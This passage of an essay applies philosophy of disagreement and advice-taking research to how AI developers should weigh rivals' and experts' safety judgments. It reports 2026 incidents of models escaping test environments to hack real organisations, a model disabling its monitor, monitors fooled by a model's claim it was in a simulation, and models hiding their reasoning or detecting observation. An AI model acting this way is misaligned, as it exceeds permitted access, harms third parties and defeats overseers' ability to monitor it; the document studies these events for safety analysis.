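This exposes a weakness in Priest's definition. Suppose 90 of every 100 releases are safe. A developer that calls every release safe is right 90% of the time, so it counts as competent, but its opinion is worthless because it says the same about the ten dangerous ones. A nervous developer that objects to all ten dangerous releases and to 60 of the safe ones is wrong 60% of the time. Yet when it objects, the chance that the release is dangerous rises from 10% to 14%, and when it doesn't object, the release is safe. The value of a rival's objections,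 like that of a superior's alarms, depends on how much more often it objects to dangerous releases than to safe ones.

### What the stronger developer already knows

A stronger developer may reply that it has already considered everything the weaker one knows. Priest accepts that you can dismiss an inferior's opinion if your superiority explains the disagreement. In one of her examples, two professors disagree about whether to admit an applicant, and only one has read a damaging letter of recommendation. The professor who has read it can expect his colleague to change her mind once she reads it.

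However, having more evidence does not always justify dismissing someone who disagrees. Priest also imagines two equally able hockey recruiters, Dixon and Spade, who want to give a scholarship to different players. Dixon has watched all eight of the team's games and Spade only seven, but nothing unusual happened in the game Spade missed. Dixon's extra evidence doesn't explain why they disagree, so he should become less confident. Similarly, a developer that has run 10,000 tests can't dismiss a rival that has seen 9,000 of them unless something in the other 1,000 supports its own answer. If the developer accepts Independence, it also can't assume that its answer is correct when explaining the disagreement.

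The reply succeeds against part of Priest's argument. Someone who already has the facts behind an opinion may learn nothing from it, even if it would be evidence for someone who knows nothing about the question. This happens when a weaker developer merely repeats the stronger one's published results.

But a company can have evidence it hasn't considered. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic later reported a fourth case, from January, that turned up in August among records the first search had missed. Nobody had better access to these records than Anthropic and its testing contractor,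 but neither had noticed the problem. News of a rival's accident prompted the review, not a dissenting opinion. Still, if a less informed critic had suggested in June that Anthropic's test environments might not be sealed, Anthropic would have been wrong to reply that it already had the records.

### Checking again without changing your mind

Priest separates changing your credence from rechecking your evidence. In her example, Professor Patterson gives his class a model essay, and a student tells him that page two has a comma where there should be a semicolon. Patterson knows more grammar than the student, but anyone can overlook a mistake in their own writing. He should lose less confidence than if a colleague had said the same thing, but he should check page two just as carefully.

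One could object that the student is Patterson's peer on this question, because authors are poor at spotting their own mistakes. Priest prefers to compare people across a whole subject, since comparing them question by question would leave hardly any peers. The objection seems right for AI developers, because their standing varies so much from one claim to another. But whether the student counts as a peer or an inferior makes little difference to what Patterson should do.

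Rechecking takes time that you could spend on something else. Priest imagines someone who calculates a tip as $47, starts reading the Treaty of Versailles, and then hears from a less able but competent friend that the tip should be $48. That person should become less confident in $47 but need not stop reading to redo the sum. Glancing out of the window takes almost no time, though, so you might as well do it if someone you think is probably wrong says it isn't sunny.

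One dissent can make a recheck worthwhile even if the release still seems safe. In the example above, a competent rival's dissent raises the chance that the release is unsafe from 15% to 29%. Suppose a recheck costs $1 million, has a 50% chance of finding a fault if there is one, and saves $10 million when it does. Its expected saving is $0.75 million before the dissent, which is less than its cost, and $1.46 million afterwards. A dissenter may also provide evidence that the developer can check. If an unknown user sends a record of the model disabling its monitor, the developer can try to reproduce the behavior without deciding how good the user's judgment is.

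### Several dissenters

Suppose several weaker developers, each with an accuracy of 0.7, call the release unsafe. The stronger developer's answer alone gives odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or 17 to 3, that the release is safe. Each weaker developer is 7/3 times as likely to say "unsafe" when a release is unsafe as when it is safe, so each independent dissent multiplies the odds of "safe" by 3/7.

| Dissenters | Odds of "safe" if they are independent | Credence if they are independent | Credence if they all repeat one analysis |
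|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 to 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 17 to 7 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 51 to 49 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 3 | about 4 to 9 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

Two independent dissenters almost exactly balance the stronger developer's opinion, although they would win a majority vote. If three dissent independently, the release is more likely to be unsafe than safe. But if the second and third have only repeated the first one's analysis, their dissent adds no evidence.

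The stronger developer may not know whether its rivals worked separately. If there is a 20% chance that all three relied on one analysis, and they were otherwise independent, its credence that the release is safe should be 0.53. If the chance is 50%, its credence should be 0.64. Even a small chance of a shared analysis matters because three independent rivals would all call a safe release unsafe only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), while three relying on one analysis would do so 30% of the time.

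This helps to assess Priest's most surprising claim, that an inferior's dissent can sometimes count for more than a peer's. She imagines a philosopher, Quinn, who has discussed her own theory of moral excuses with many colleagues. Quinn's sister, who is not a philosopher, then rejects it. Priest thinks Quinn should lose more confidence than if another colleague had objected, because Quinn's colleagues have similar training and her sister may notice something they have all missed.

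Whether this is right depends on how independent the next colleague would be. Suppose one dissent has already lowered a developer's credence to 0.71. A second rival that merely repeats the first doesn't change it, but dissent from an independent outsider with an accuracy of only 0.6 lowers it to 0.62. If the second rival had done its own analysis, its dissent would have lowered the credence to 0.51.

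### How independent are developers' errors?

Besides hiring from one another, AI developers test their models in similar ways and use the same benchmarks, so a fault in one benchmark can mislead them all. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes a fault in SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of whether AI agents can fix bugs in real software. Users discovered that agents were searching the software's change history for information about later versions. Developers who trusted the scores would all have overestimated their models' skill.

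Researchers have measured shared errors more directly in AI models than in the companies that build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

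In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three equally noisy forecasts whose errors are correlated this strongly helps only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77)).

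*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such results depend on how researchers assume independent answers would look, and on which models and questions they compare. For instance, if two strangers knew nothing about Spiro's questions and gave every one a 50% chance, their errors would be perfectly correlated even though neither had influenced the other, because they would miss by the same amount each time.

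Errors in models can affect executives' judgment when developers use models to check other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading a less accurate one tends to score it too highly, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have given them itself. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the records of its incidents. The monitors would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Developers that rely on similar monitors could all miss the same danger.

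### Four companies and one contractor

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case. All four cases involved Irregular, a start-up that tests models for several leading developers, and a test environment that unintentionally gave the models internet access, so they were not four independent mistakes. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the cases disclosed up to then as "not materially separate incidents". Google's disclosure came later, but Irregular attributed that case to the same issue, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

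These four failures were not independent, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence. They are weak evidence that developers' own judgments tend to go wrong together, and no evidence of whether developers make the same mistakes about catastrophe. They do show that one supplier can give several companies the same false belief, in this case that a test was sealed off from the internet. The companies could have checked this, and Anthropic acknowledged that both it and Irregular should have tested for internet access and read the records more thoroughly.

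Two other incidents had different causes. In the Hugging Face case, an OpenAI agent reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In another test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access but did not explain how they could use it, and models from OpenAI and another developer exceeded the limits of the exercise. Because these failures did not all come from one contractor, they are better evidence of a common weakness, perhaps too much confidence that agents would stay within a test.

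Anthropic also changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July it regarded its incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. Nothing in its pre-release checks had suggested misbehaviour this serious. Irregular saw nothing particularly notable about any one model's behaviour. Anthropic's conclusion covers only its own models. If other developers missed the same fault in their own models, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared blind spot than a misconfigured test is.

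A shared blind spot is most dangerous when every developer agrees. Suppose the stronger developer and all three weaker ones call a release safe. If their errors are independent, the stronger developer's credence that the release is safe should be 0.99. That credence should drop to 0.78 if there is a 10% chance that they all rely on a faulty test that would make any release look safe. If an outsider with an accuracy of 0.6 then uses a different test and calls the release unsafe, it should fall further, to 0.70. Without the risk of a shared fault, the same dissent would lower it only from 0.99 to 0.98.

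## How a developer can recognise a better judge than itself

A developer can defer to its superiors only if it can tell who they are, and recognising an expert seems to take expertise. Philosophers call this the *novice/expert problem*, and Plato raised it in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Suppose two rivals give a company with few safety researchers opposite answers about whether a safeguard will hold. The company needs advice because it cannot follow the technical arguments well enough to see who is right, so it cannot use those arguments to choose between the rivals.

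### Is trust in an expert blind?

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), Hardwig argues that you can have good reason to believe something without having any evidence for it yourself. If you have good reason to think that a cancer researcher has studied a drug properly, you can reasonably believe her when she says it doesn't work. But you can catch only the more obvious frauds, because judging a doctor's competence generally requires knowing what doctors know. You could ask other doctors, but then you would be relying on them. In a later paper, Hardwig called a layperson's trust "at least partially blind". When experts disagree and you cannot rank them, he thinks you must either suspend belief or choose on some non-rational basis. He thinks you should not read up on the subject a little and make your own diagnosis.

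Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks novices can often see more than this. Imagine that you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and find that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. You can tell that this speaker is unreliable without knowing anything about cars. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that can help a novice choose between two experts:

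- the arguments each expert gives,
- the agreement of other experts,
- appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including formal credentials,
- the experts' interests and biases, and
- their track records.

He accepts that novices will often lack enough of this evidence to decide. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical that assessing the experts reliably gives a novice better-justified beliefs.

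A frontier developer has an advantage over most novices because it already knows a good deal about AI. Experts can rate one another through what the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls *calibration*. A scientist calibrates a colleague directly by comparing the colleague's answers with her own, and indirectly by asking other scientists whom she has already calibrated directly. A developer can do both on questions it has settled. For example, if it has discovered that a certain trick defeats a safeguard, it can find out whether a rival knew. To preserve independence, it need only avoid using its own reasoning about the disputed claim to calibrate a rival.

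### Subtle fields and trespassers

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field *obvious* if outsiders can see whether its experts succeed. Anyone can tell, for example, whether a mechanic has made the car start. In a *subtle* field outsiders cannot tell. Most people could not distinguish a good proof in number theory from nonsense. Outsiders can sometimes check a subtle field through another field that relies on it. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physicists' results, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work. A subtle field that cannot be checked this way is a *cognitive island*, where only experts can recognise experts. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics may be islands. High finance before the mortgage crash was at least a *cognitive swamp*, a field that outsiders could check only with great difficulty.

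AI capability is fairly easy to judge, since an agent either breaks into a test server or fails to. Safety is harder to judge, because a well-behaved model may give the same test results as one that behaves well only when it detects a test. In September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam pointed out that models are getting better at telling when they are being watched, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. The risk of catastrophe is probably hard to judge too, because nobody can observe it directly, but it depends partly on things people can observe, such as how well models hack.

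Nguyen warns that in fields like these, someone with poor judgment may choose advisers who share the same faults and then grow more confident because they agree. This *runaway echo chamber*, as he calls it, requires no laziness or dishonesty. A developer that underestimates the danger could sincerely regard alarmed evaluators as incompetent, hire relaxed ones and take comfort from their reports. It would also struggle to hire a better judge. In an example Nguyen borrows from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, a university dean cannot judge job candidates in other fields and has to trust the departments. An executive without a safety background has no such department to ask when choosing a head of safety.

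Someone's success in one field can also make them seem a better judge of another field than they are. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Researchers tested such treatments and found that they lacked the benefits he had promised. Ballantyne calls people like Pauling *epistemic trespassers* because they pass judgment in a field where they lack the necessary evidence or the skill to interpret it. Trespassing is hard to avoid on what he calls *hybridized questions*, which draw on several fields. Explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, for instance, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography.

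Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a hybridized question too. A developer that answers it confidently, relying only on its machine-learning engineers, is trespassing on the fields of virologists, security specialists and political scientists. Ballantyne objects to experts holding confident opinions on questions outside their field, but not to their investigating them. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit, but argue that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. So a company that has learned a lot about neighbouring fields still has to recognise the experts in them.

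### Arguments, and testing each other's models

A novice cannot check most of what experts say in support of their views. Goldman calls such statements *esoteric*. But a novice can observe how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more, even if the novice cannot judge the answers. Goldman warns against relying on how quick or smooth the answers are, since a well-coached witness can seem better informed than she is. AI executives seldom debate in enough detail to provide much evidence of this kind. They mostly publish essays and give interviews, and a communications team can prepare their answers.

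Testing a model gives a company more evidence, because confirming a fault is usually easier than finding one. If a rival reports that a certain prompt makes the company's model help with a cyberattack, the company can try the prompt itself. In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that in tests of factual accuracy Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while its own reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. Anthropic had a commercial reason to find o3 worse than its own models, so its favourable verdict is more credible than the same verdict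 from OpenAI would have been.

Those models are now out of date, and the exercise compared how models behaved, which is poor evidence of how accurately their makers judge danger. But a similar exercise could measure one relevant skill, finding faults. Suppose your company and a rival separately test the same model. You find 12 faults, the rival finds 20, and 8 faults are on both lists. You found 8 of the rival's 20, or 40%, while the rival found 8 of your 12, or 67%. If the searches were independent and all faults were equally easy to find, the rival is better at finding them, and the model has about 30 faults (12 × 20 / 8), an estimate made much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. You can check the rival's results by reproducing every fault on its list.

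The estimate will be too low if both teams look in the same places, and both may miss a fault that a model conceals. Secrecy is another obstacle, because the newest models matter most for a forecast of catastrophe, and a rival can test unreleased models only if their owner lets it. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

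### Agreement among other experts

A company that cannot choose between two rivals could ask which of them most other experts agree with. Goldman warns that this can mislead when experts copy one another, and gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. He states the condition for a second opinion to count. Suppose one expert, X, has said that a model is dangerous and another, Y, then agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds of danger by

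P(Y agrees | X says "dangerous" and the model is dangerous) / P(Y agrees | X says "dangerous" and the model is safe).

If Y would agree with X 90% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing. If Y would agree 90% of the time when X is right but only 45% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles the odds that X is right. Y could meet this condition by running a separate experiment, or by reading X's reasons, looking for objections that X overlooked, and agreeing only after answering them.

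In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions doesn't hold in general and that his proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement could be evidence if, for example, choosing a leader took some judgment. Suppose experienced safety researchers could work for any AI company and most of them choose the same one. Even if they then believe whatever its leaders tell them, their choice is some evidence that the leaders are good judges, though pay may also have influenced it.

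In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If nobody took further measures against AI risks, the experts on average estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause such harm within five years, and a 16.6% chance that competition between developers would. With practical safety measures in place, their estimate for competition fell to 10% or less, but none of the 24 risks fell to 5% or below.

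The estimate for competition counts against Zuckerberg's view that developers' own incentives will keep them careful. It gives an undecided company some reason, though not a very strong one, to think Amodei is the better judge of that question. A cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone, so a developer could accept the experts' figures and still doubt that AI will kill millions. Saeri and colleagues also describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

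An average can also hide wide disagreement. The 95% confidence interval around the 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but it describes uncertainty about the average, not how far apart the experts were. If 100 experts had rated that risk, this interval would imply a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points in their answers. Some would then have thought catastrophe very unlikely, and others would have put its probability above 40%. A developer that considers a rival's estimate extreme may therefore find that many experts share it.

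The Delphi method also makes Goldman's condition harder to check, because an expert's agreement adds evidence if they changed their answer for a good reason, but not if they just moved towards the group's average. A developer should therefore read the first-round answers as well as the last, and the reasons experts gave for changing their minds.

### Outside reviews

A third party can also assess the experts themselves. Safety grades do this, but a rival can learn more from a detailed review of a company's reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by sabotaging its work or otherwise acting against its intentions. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the report and agreed about the level of risk, but questioned some of the arguments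 and evidence. A developer in a dispute with Anthropic could use this review to see which steps METR doubted and decide whether they matter to the dispute.

A company usually decides which reviewers to invite and what to show them. If it invites outsiders only when it expects a good verdict, favourable reviews are weaker evidence than they seem. Confidentiality can also prevent a reviewer from publishing the facts behind a conclusion. Readers then have to trust the reviewer instead of the company, and Hardwig would say that these readers have only extended their reliance on experts.

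Reviewers can also share the mistakes of the people they review. Goldman counts credentials as a kind of agreement, because examiners pass students who accept the same methods and facts as they do. If METR and a developer rely on the same flawed test, METR may give the developer high marks for using it. A rival should put more trust in a review that raises problems the developer had missed, since a reviewer who shared the developer's assumptions would be unlikely to find them.

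### Interests and biases

Financial interests are often the easiest of the five to observe. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could arise without anyone lying if drug companies paid mainly for studies of drugs they already expected to do well, or published only the results they liked. AI companies can do the same with safety tests, so a long list of passed tests may mislead even if every result is genuine.

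Goldman thinks a novice may trust one expert over another if only the other has a known bias. That seldom settles a dispute between AI developers, because all of them have money at stake. Outsiders also can't easily see how pay, shares and promotions affect the people who made a judgment. A statement against a company's interests can be revealing, as Anthropic's verdict on o3 was, but a company may sometimes gain more from a reputation for candour than it loses by admitting a fault.

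Hardwig observes that accusations of bias do more damage in a layperson's discussion with an expert than in one between peers, because peers can test each other's arguments. A developer that can rerun a rival's tests can largely ignore the rival's motives. But if the rival keeps the tests secret, the developer has to judge the rival's honesty, much as a layperson would, however good its own engineers are.

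A bias that affects the whole industry is harder to detect. Goldman notes that researchers in a field may habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to attract funding. AI developers might all overstate what their models can do for similar reasons. If so, comparing their interests would not expose the error.

### Track records without a catastrophe

Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence. A claim that is esoteric today can later become *exoteric*, meaning that novices can check it. In 2001 few people could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge or method, even if novices have no idea what it is. A correct answer is especially impressive when there were many to choose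 from, as when a doctor has to work out which of thousands of drugs will cure a patient. So a developer that correctly predicts exactly which safeguard will fail, and how, shows more expertise than one that predicts only that something will go wrong.

You cannot apply this method directly to AI catastrophe, because none has happened. Years without one provide very little evidence about who is right. Suppose one developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% a year and another puts it at 0.1%, and you think each equally likely to be correct. A year without a catastrophe is almost as likely on the first view (95%) as on the second (99.9%). After ten such years, your credence in the first view should have fallen only from 0.5 to about 0.38. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the more worried developer's view, but it would come too late to use.

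Developers can instead record forecasts about the steps that might lead to a catastrophe.

| Step | A forecast that people can check |
|---|---|
| The next models are capable enough | The share of a fixed set of hacking tasks that the next model will complete |
| The safeguards fail | Whether outside testers will break a given safeguard within a month |
| Nobody contains the damage | How long a bank will take to restore its systems in a rehearsed attack |

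Suppose two developers forecast whether testers will break each of 20 safeguards. One gives every safeguard an 80% chance of breaking, the other gives every one 50%, and the testers break 16. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the safeguard broke and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. The first developer scores (16 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 20 = 0.16, and the second scores 0.25. Twenty forecasts are too few to rank developers of similar skill, but they are a better start than comparing reputations.

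In September 2026, Amodei warned that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. This forecast will be hard to score because, if no takeover happens by September 2027, he could fairly say that he only claimed one was possible. He would have given rivals a better test of his judgment by predicting, for instance, that by then a swarm would be able to seize 10,000 computers in a sealed test network.

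Good forecasts about one step may not carry over to the others, and a developer that predicts failures in today's safeguards might lose its advantage as models change. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning, which would make past experience with models that reasoned more openly less reliable as a guide. Even so, a developer that refuses to make checkable forecasts gives others little reason to regard it as a superior.

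### Whose opinion is the company's?

Even when a developer has good reason to rank a rival highly, it may defer to the wrong people there. Suppose the rival's executives have a credence of 0.2 that their next model is dangerous, and its safety team has 0.6. If the developer regards the rival as its superior because of that safety team's excellence, it should move towards 0.6. But a press release would probably give only the executives' view, and the developer might have no reason to think they are better judges than it is.

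Executives may still know things that no single team does. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, based on measurements from 2.5 million pictures. Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and many of the 99 would not have known how the team arrived at a given number. Hardwig suggests that in such cases perhaps only the group knows the result. A company's forecast of catastrophe is similar if one team understands the model's capabilities, another understands its safeguards, and the executives combine what both tell them. But the physicists met to argue over the analysis before they published it under all their names, whereas an AI company can announce that a model is safe without asking its safety staff to sign the statement.

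Mills reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

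The report is significant evidence because it reflects the views of two dozen people close to models that no outsider can test. But two dozen is too few to show what share of the staff is worried, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Executives and staff may not disagree about the danger itself. Altman publicly praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for limits on AI development across the industry, and Amodei has called for a slower pace. Part of the quarrel seems to be over whether executives will act on fears they share with their staff.

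Outsiders can learn about such divisions only if employees are free to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He says talking to METR was his job.

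These accounts may conflict more about why OpenAI punished the researchers than about what they did, since someone can break a rule about information while doing safety work. Outsiders do not know enough to decide between the accounts. The researchers also said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, a rival has to consider this possibility when interpreting silence from OpenAI's staff.

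Suppose your credence is 0.3 that a rival's new model is dangerous. If its employees feel free to speak, someone will raise the alarm in public 80% of the time when a model is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is safe. Silence should lower your credence to 0.09. Now suppose fear cuts the chances of an alarm to a quarter of those figures, 20% and 2.5%. Silence should lower your credence only to 0.26. An alarm should raise your credence to 0.77 in both cases, because an alarm is still eight times as likely when the model is dangerous as when it is safe. A developer that wants its rivals to trust its reassurances could let an outside evaluator poll its safety staff anonymously, put the same questions to its executives, and publish both sets of answers.

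## How reliably developers can rank themselves

To rank a rival, a developer also has to know how good its own judgment is. In psychological studies, mostly of students taking tests and quizzes, weak performers tend to rate themselves far too highly compared with others, while strong performers often rate themselves too low. So a developer's impression that it is the best judge in the industry, or only an average one, is poor evidence of where it actually ranks.

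### Unskilled and unaware

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, asked Cornell students how well they had done on a test compared with other students. In one study, 65 students rated 30 jokes, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. On average, the quarter who did worst had done better than about 12% of the group, but thought they had done better than 58%. The researchers then tested 45 students on logic and 84 on grammar, with 20 questions each.

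| Test | Bottom quarter: actual percentile | Bottom quarter: own estimate | Top quarter: actual percentile | Top quarter: own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |

Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that noticing a grammatical mistake takes the same knowledge as avoiding one. A few weeks after the grammar test, they brought back the 17 worst students and the 19 best, and had each of them grade five other students' tests. The grades given by the best students had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for those given by the worst. The best students then raised their estimates of their own rank, apparently because they had assumed others would find the test as easy as they had. The worst students did not lower their estimates, even after seeing better answers than their own. In a final study of 140 students,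 a ten-minute lesson in logic helped weak students see how badly they had done.

The grading experiment is the most relevant to AI developers. A company with a weak safety team could read a rival's excellent risk report without noticing that it was better than the company's own. Exchanging work may therefore help strong developers discover that they are strong, but weak developers may need training before they can judge where they stand.

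### How much of the effect is statistical?

The psychologists Krueger and Mueller objected that a pattern like the one in the table can appear even if weak performers are no worse than others at judging themselves. Suppose nobody has any idea how well they did, and everyone guesses the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, will overestimate themselves by 52.5 points, and the top quarter, whose true average is 87.5, will underestimate themselves by 22.5. Those errors are close to the ones Kruger and Dunning found. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) also explains the pattern without psychology, by the limits of the scale, since someone at the very bottom can hardly underestimate their rank and someone at the top can hardly overestimate it.

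Kruger and Dunning replied that regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to go with less extreme estimates, did not adequately explain their data. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated the tests with far more people, recruiting 3,515 online for the grammar test and 3,543 for the logic test. They compared two explanations. In both, people estimate their scores by combining what they already believed about their ability with their impression of which questions they got right. This alone makes weak performers overestimate their scores, because a sensible person who expects to do fairly well will not abandon that belief after one confusing test. In one of the explanations, weak performers are also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

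Let *c* be the share of questions someone answers correctly, and let ε be the chance that they are mistaken about whether a given answer is correct. The share they will think they got right is

(1 − ε) × *c* + ε × (1 − *c*).

In the first explanation, ε is the same for everyone. In the second, ε falls as the score rises, and this version fitted both sets of data better. For grammar, the best fit was ε = 0.45 − 0.1*c*. Under this formula, someone with 5 right answers out of 20 would think they had about 9, and someone with 15 would think they had about 11, before taking into account their earlier beliefs about their ability.

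The worst performers seem to have less insight into their own performance, but the difference is small. Even someone with a perfect grammar score would misjudge about 35% of their own answers, compared with 45% for someone who got everything wrong. The effect may also vary by subject, since *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* found little sign of it in creative tasks. For a developer, it may matter more that nearly everyone judges their own performance poorly. A company cannot infer from its self-doubt that it is competent.

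Being sure of an opinion is no better a guide. In *Is belief superiority justified by superior knowledge?*, Hall and Raimi (2018) studied people who thought their own views on four political issues were superior to other people's. They also thought they were better informed, but tests showed they had the largest gaps between what they thought they knew and what they actually knew. When they could choose further reading, they often preferred material that agreed with them. An executive who considers every other position on slowing down inferior has therefore probably overestimated how much they know about it, though they don't necessarily know less than everyone else.

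### Taking advice

Other experiments measure how far people move when someone disagrees with them. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate),

which is 0 if the participant ignores the adviser and 1 if they adopt the adviser's answer. In Yaniv (2004), *Receiving Other People's Advice*, 30 students dated 15 historical events. In the sample question, a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and an adviser suggests 1830. Moving halfway would give about 1867, very close to the true date of 1869.

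Yaniv drew each piece of advice at random from the answers of 50 earlier participants, so there was no general reason to think the advisers were worse than the students. Yet the students gave advice an average weight of only 0.27, which would move the guess about the canal from 1905 to about 1885. Of the 30 students, 28 gave the advice less than half the weight on average, even though Yaniv paid them for accuracy. Those who knew more history gave it even less. People also gave less weight to advice that was further from their own estimate, which suggests that two developers at opposite extremes will influence each other least.

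Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not the reasons for the adviser's. AI developers have this problem more severely, because each keeps many of its test results secret. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports earlier experiments in which people discounted both good and poor advice, even though they noticed the difference in quality. Advisers also lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. If executives react in the same way, one embarrassing failure could lead rivals to distrust a careful developer for longer than they should.

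*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% towards those described neutrally and 48% towards those who sounded like experts. So people who had reason to think an adviser was their superior gave the advice slightly less than the 50% weight that the equal weight view recommends for a peer. Even advisers who seemed low quality received nearly a third of the weight. These are averages, so some people may have adopted the expert's answer completely while others ignored it.

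An AI developer could accept that a rival is its superior and still defer to it too little. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, showed 89 people a cloud of moving dots for half a second and asked which way most of the dots were going. Each participant worked with seven artificial advisers, including one more accurate than they were, one less accurate, and one that matched them in accuracy and confidence. In the second of two experiments, the researchers told participants how good they and the adviser were. People relied more on better advisers, but they still gave their own judgment too much weight, and they lost the most potential accuracy when the adviser was good.

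### When strong judges defer too much

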